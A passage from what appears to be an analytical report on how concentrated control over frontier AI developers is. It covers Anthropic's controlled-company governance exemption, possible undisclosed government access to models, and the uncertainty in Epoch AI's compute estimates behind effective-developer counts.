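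The same question can arise at private companies that aren't trying to game anything. The Standard reports that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because of the trust's power over its board. This exempts Anthropic from the requirement to have an independent committee that nominates directors and oversees governance. Anthropic's committee includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president, so it should not count as a check independent of the founders.

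Secret government access is much harder to find. An intelligence agency might have a copy of a model, or a way to change one, that no public document mentions. If it could direct the models of both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the American minimum capture set would fall from two developers to one agency. Warning signs include classified contracts, orders that forbid a company to disclose what it has done for the government, and former staff who describe access that the company denies. Where the measurer cannot check, they should enter "unknown" in the table and add a second set of figures that assumes the access exists. The OECD cautions that leaving out whatever is hard to measure can lead to bad policy.

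Finally, a profile can look more exact than its sources allow. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that its competitor OpenAI wrote for OpenAI's own investors. The memo put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. If Anthropic had only 42 per cent of OpenAI's compute, the effective number of developers would be 4.3. Epoch also has two ways to estimate OpenAI's own compute. They nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.74 and 1.64 million H100e, but for the end of 2024 they give about 384,000 and 506,000. A change from 4.51 effective developers one year to 4.38 the next would therefore be noise, and "between four and five" is usually as much detail as the data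 can support.
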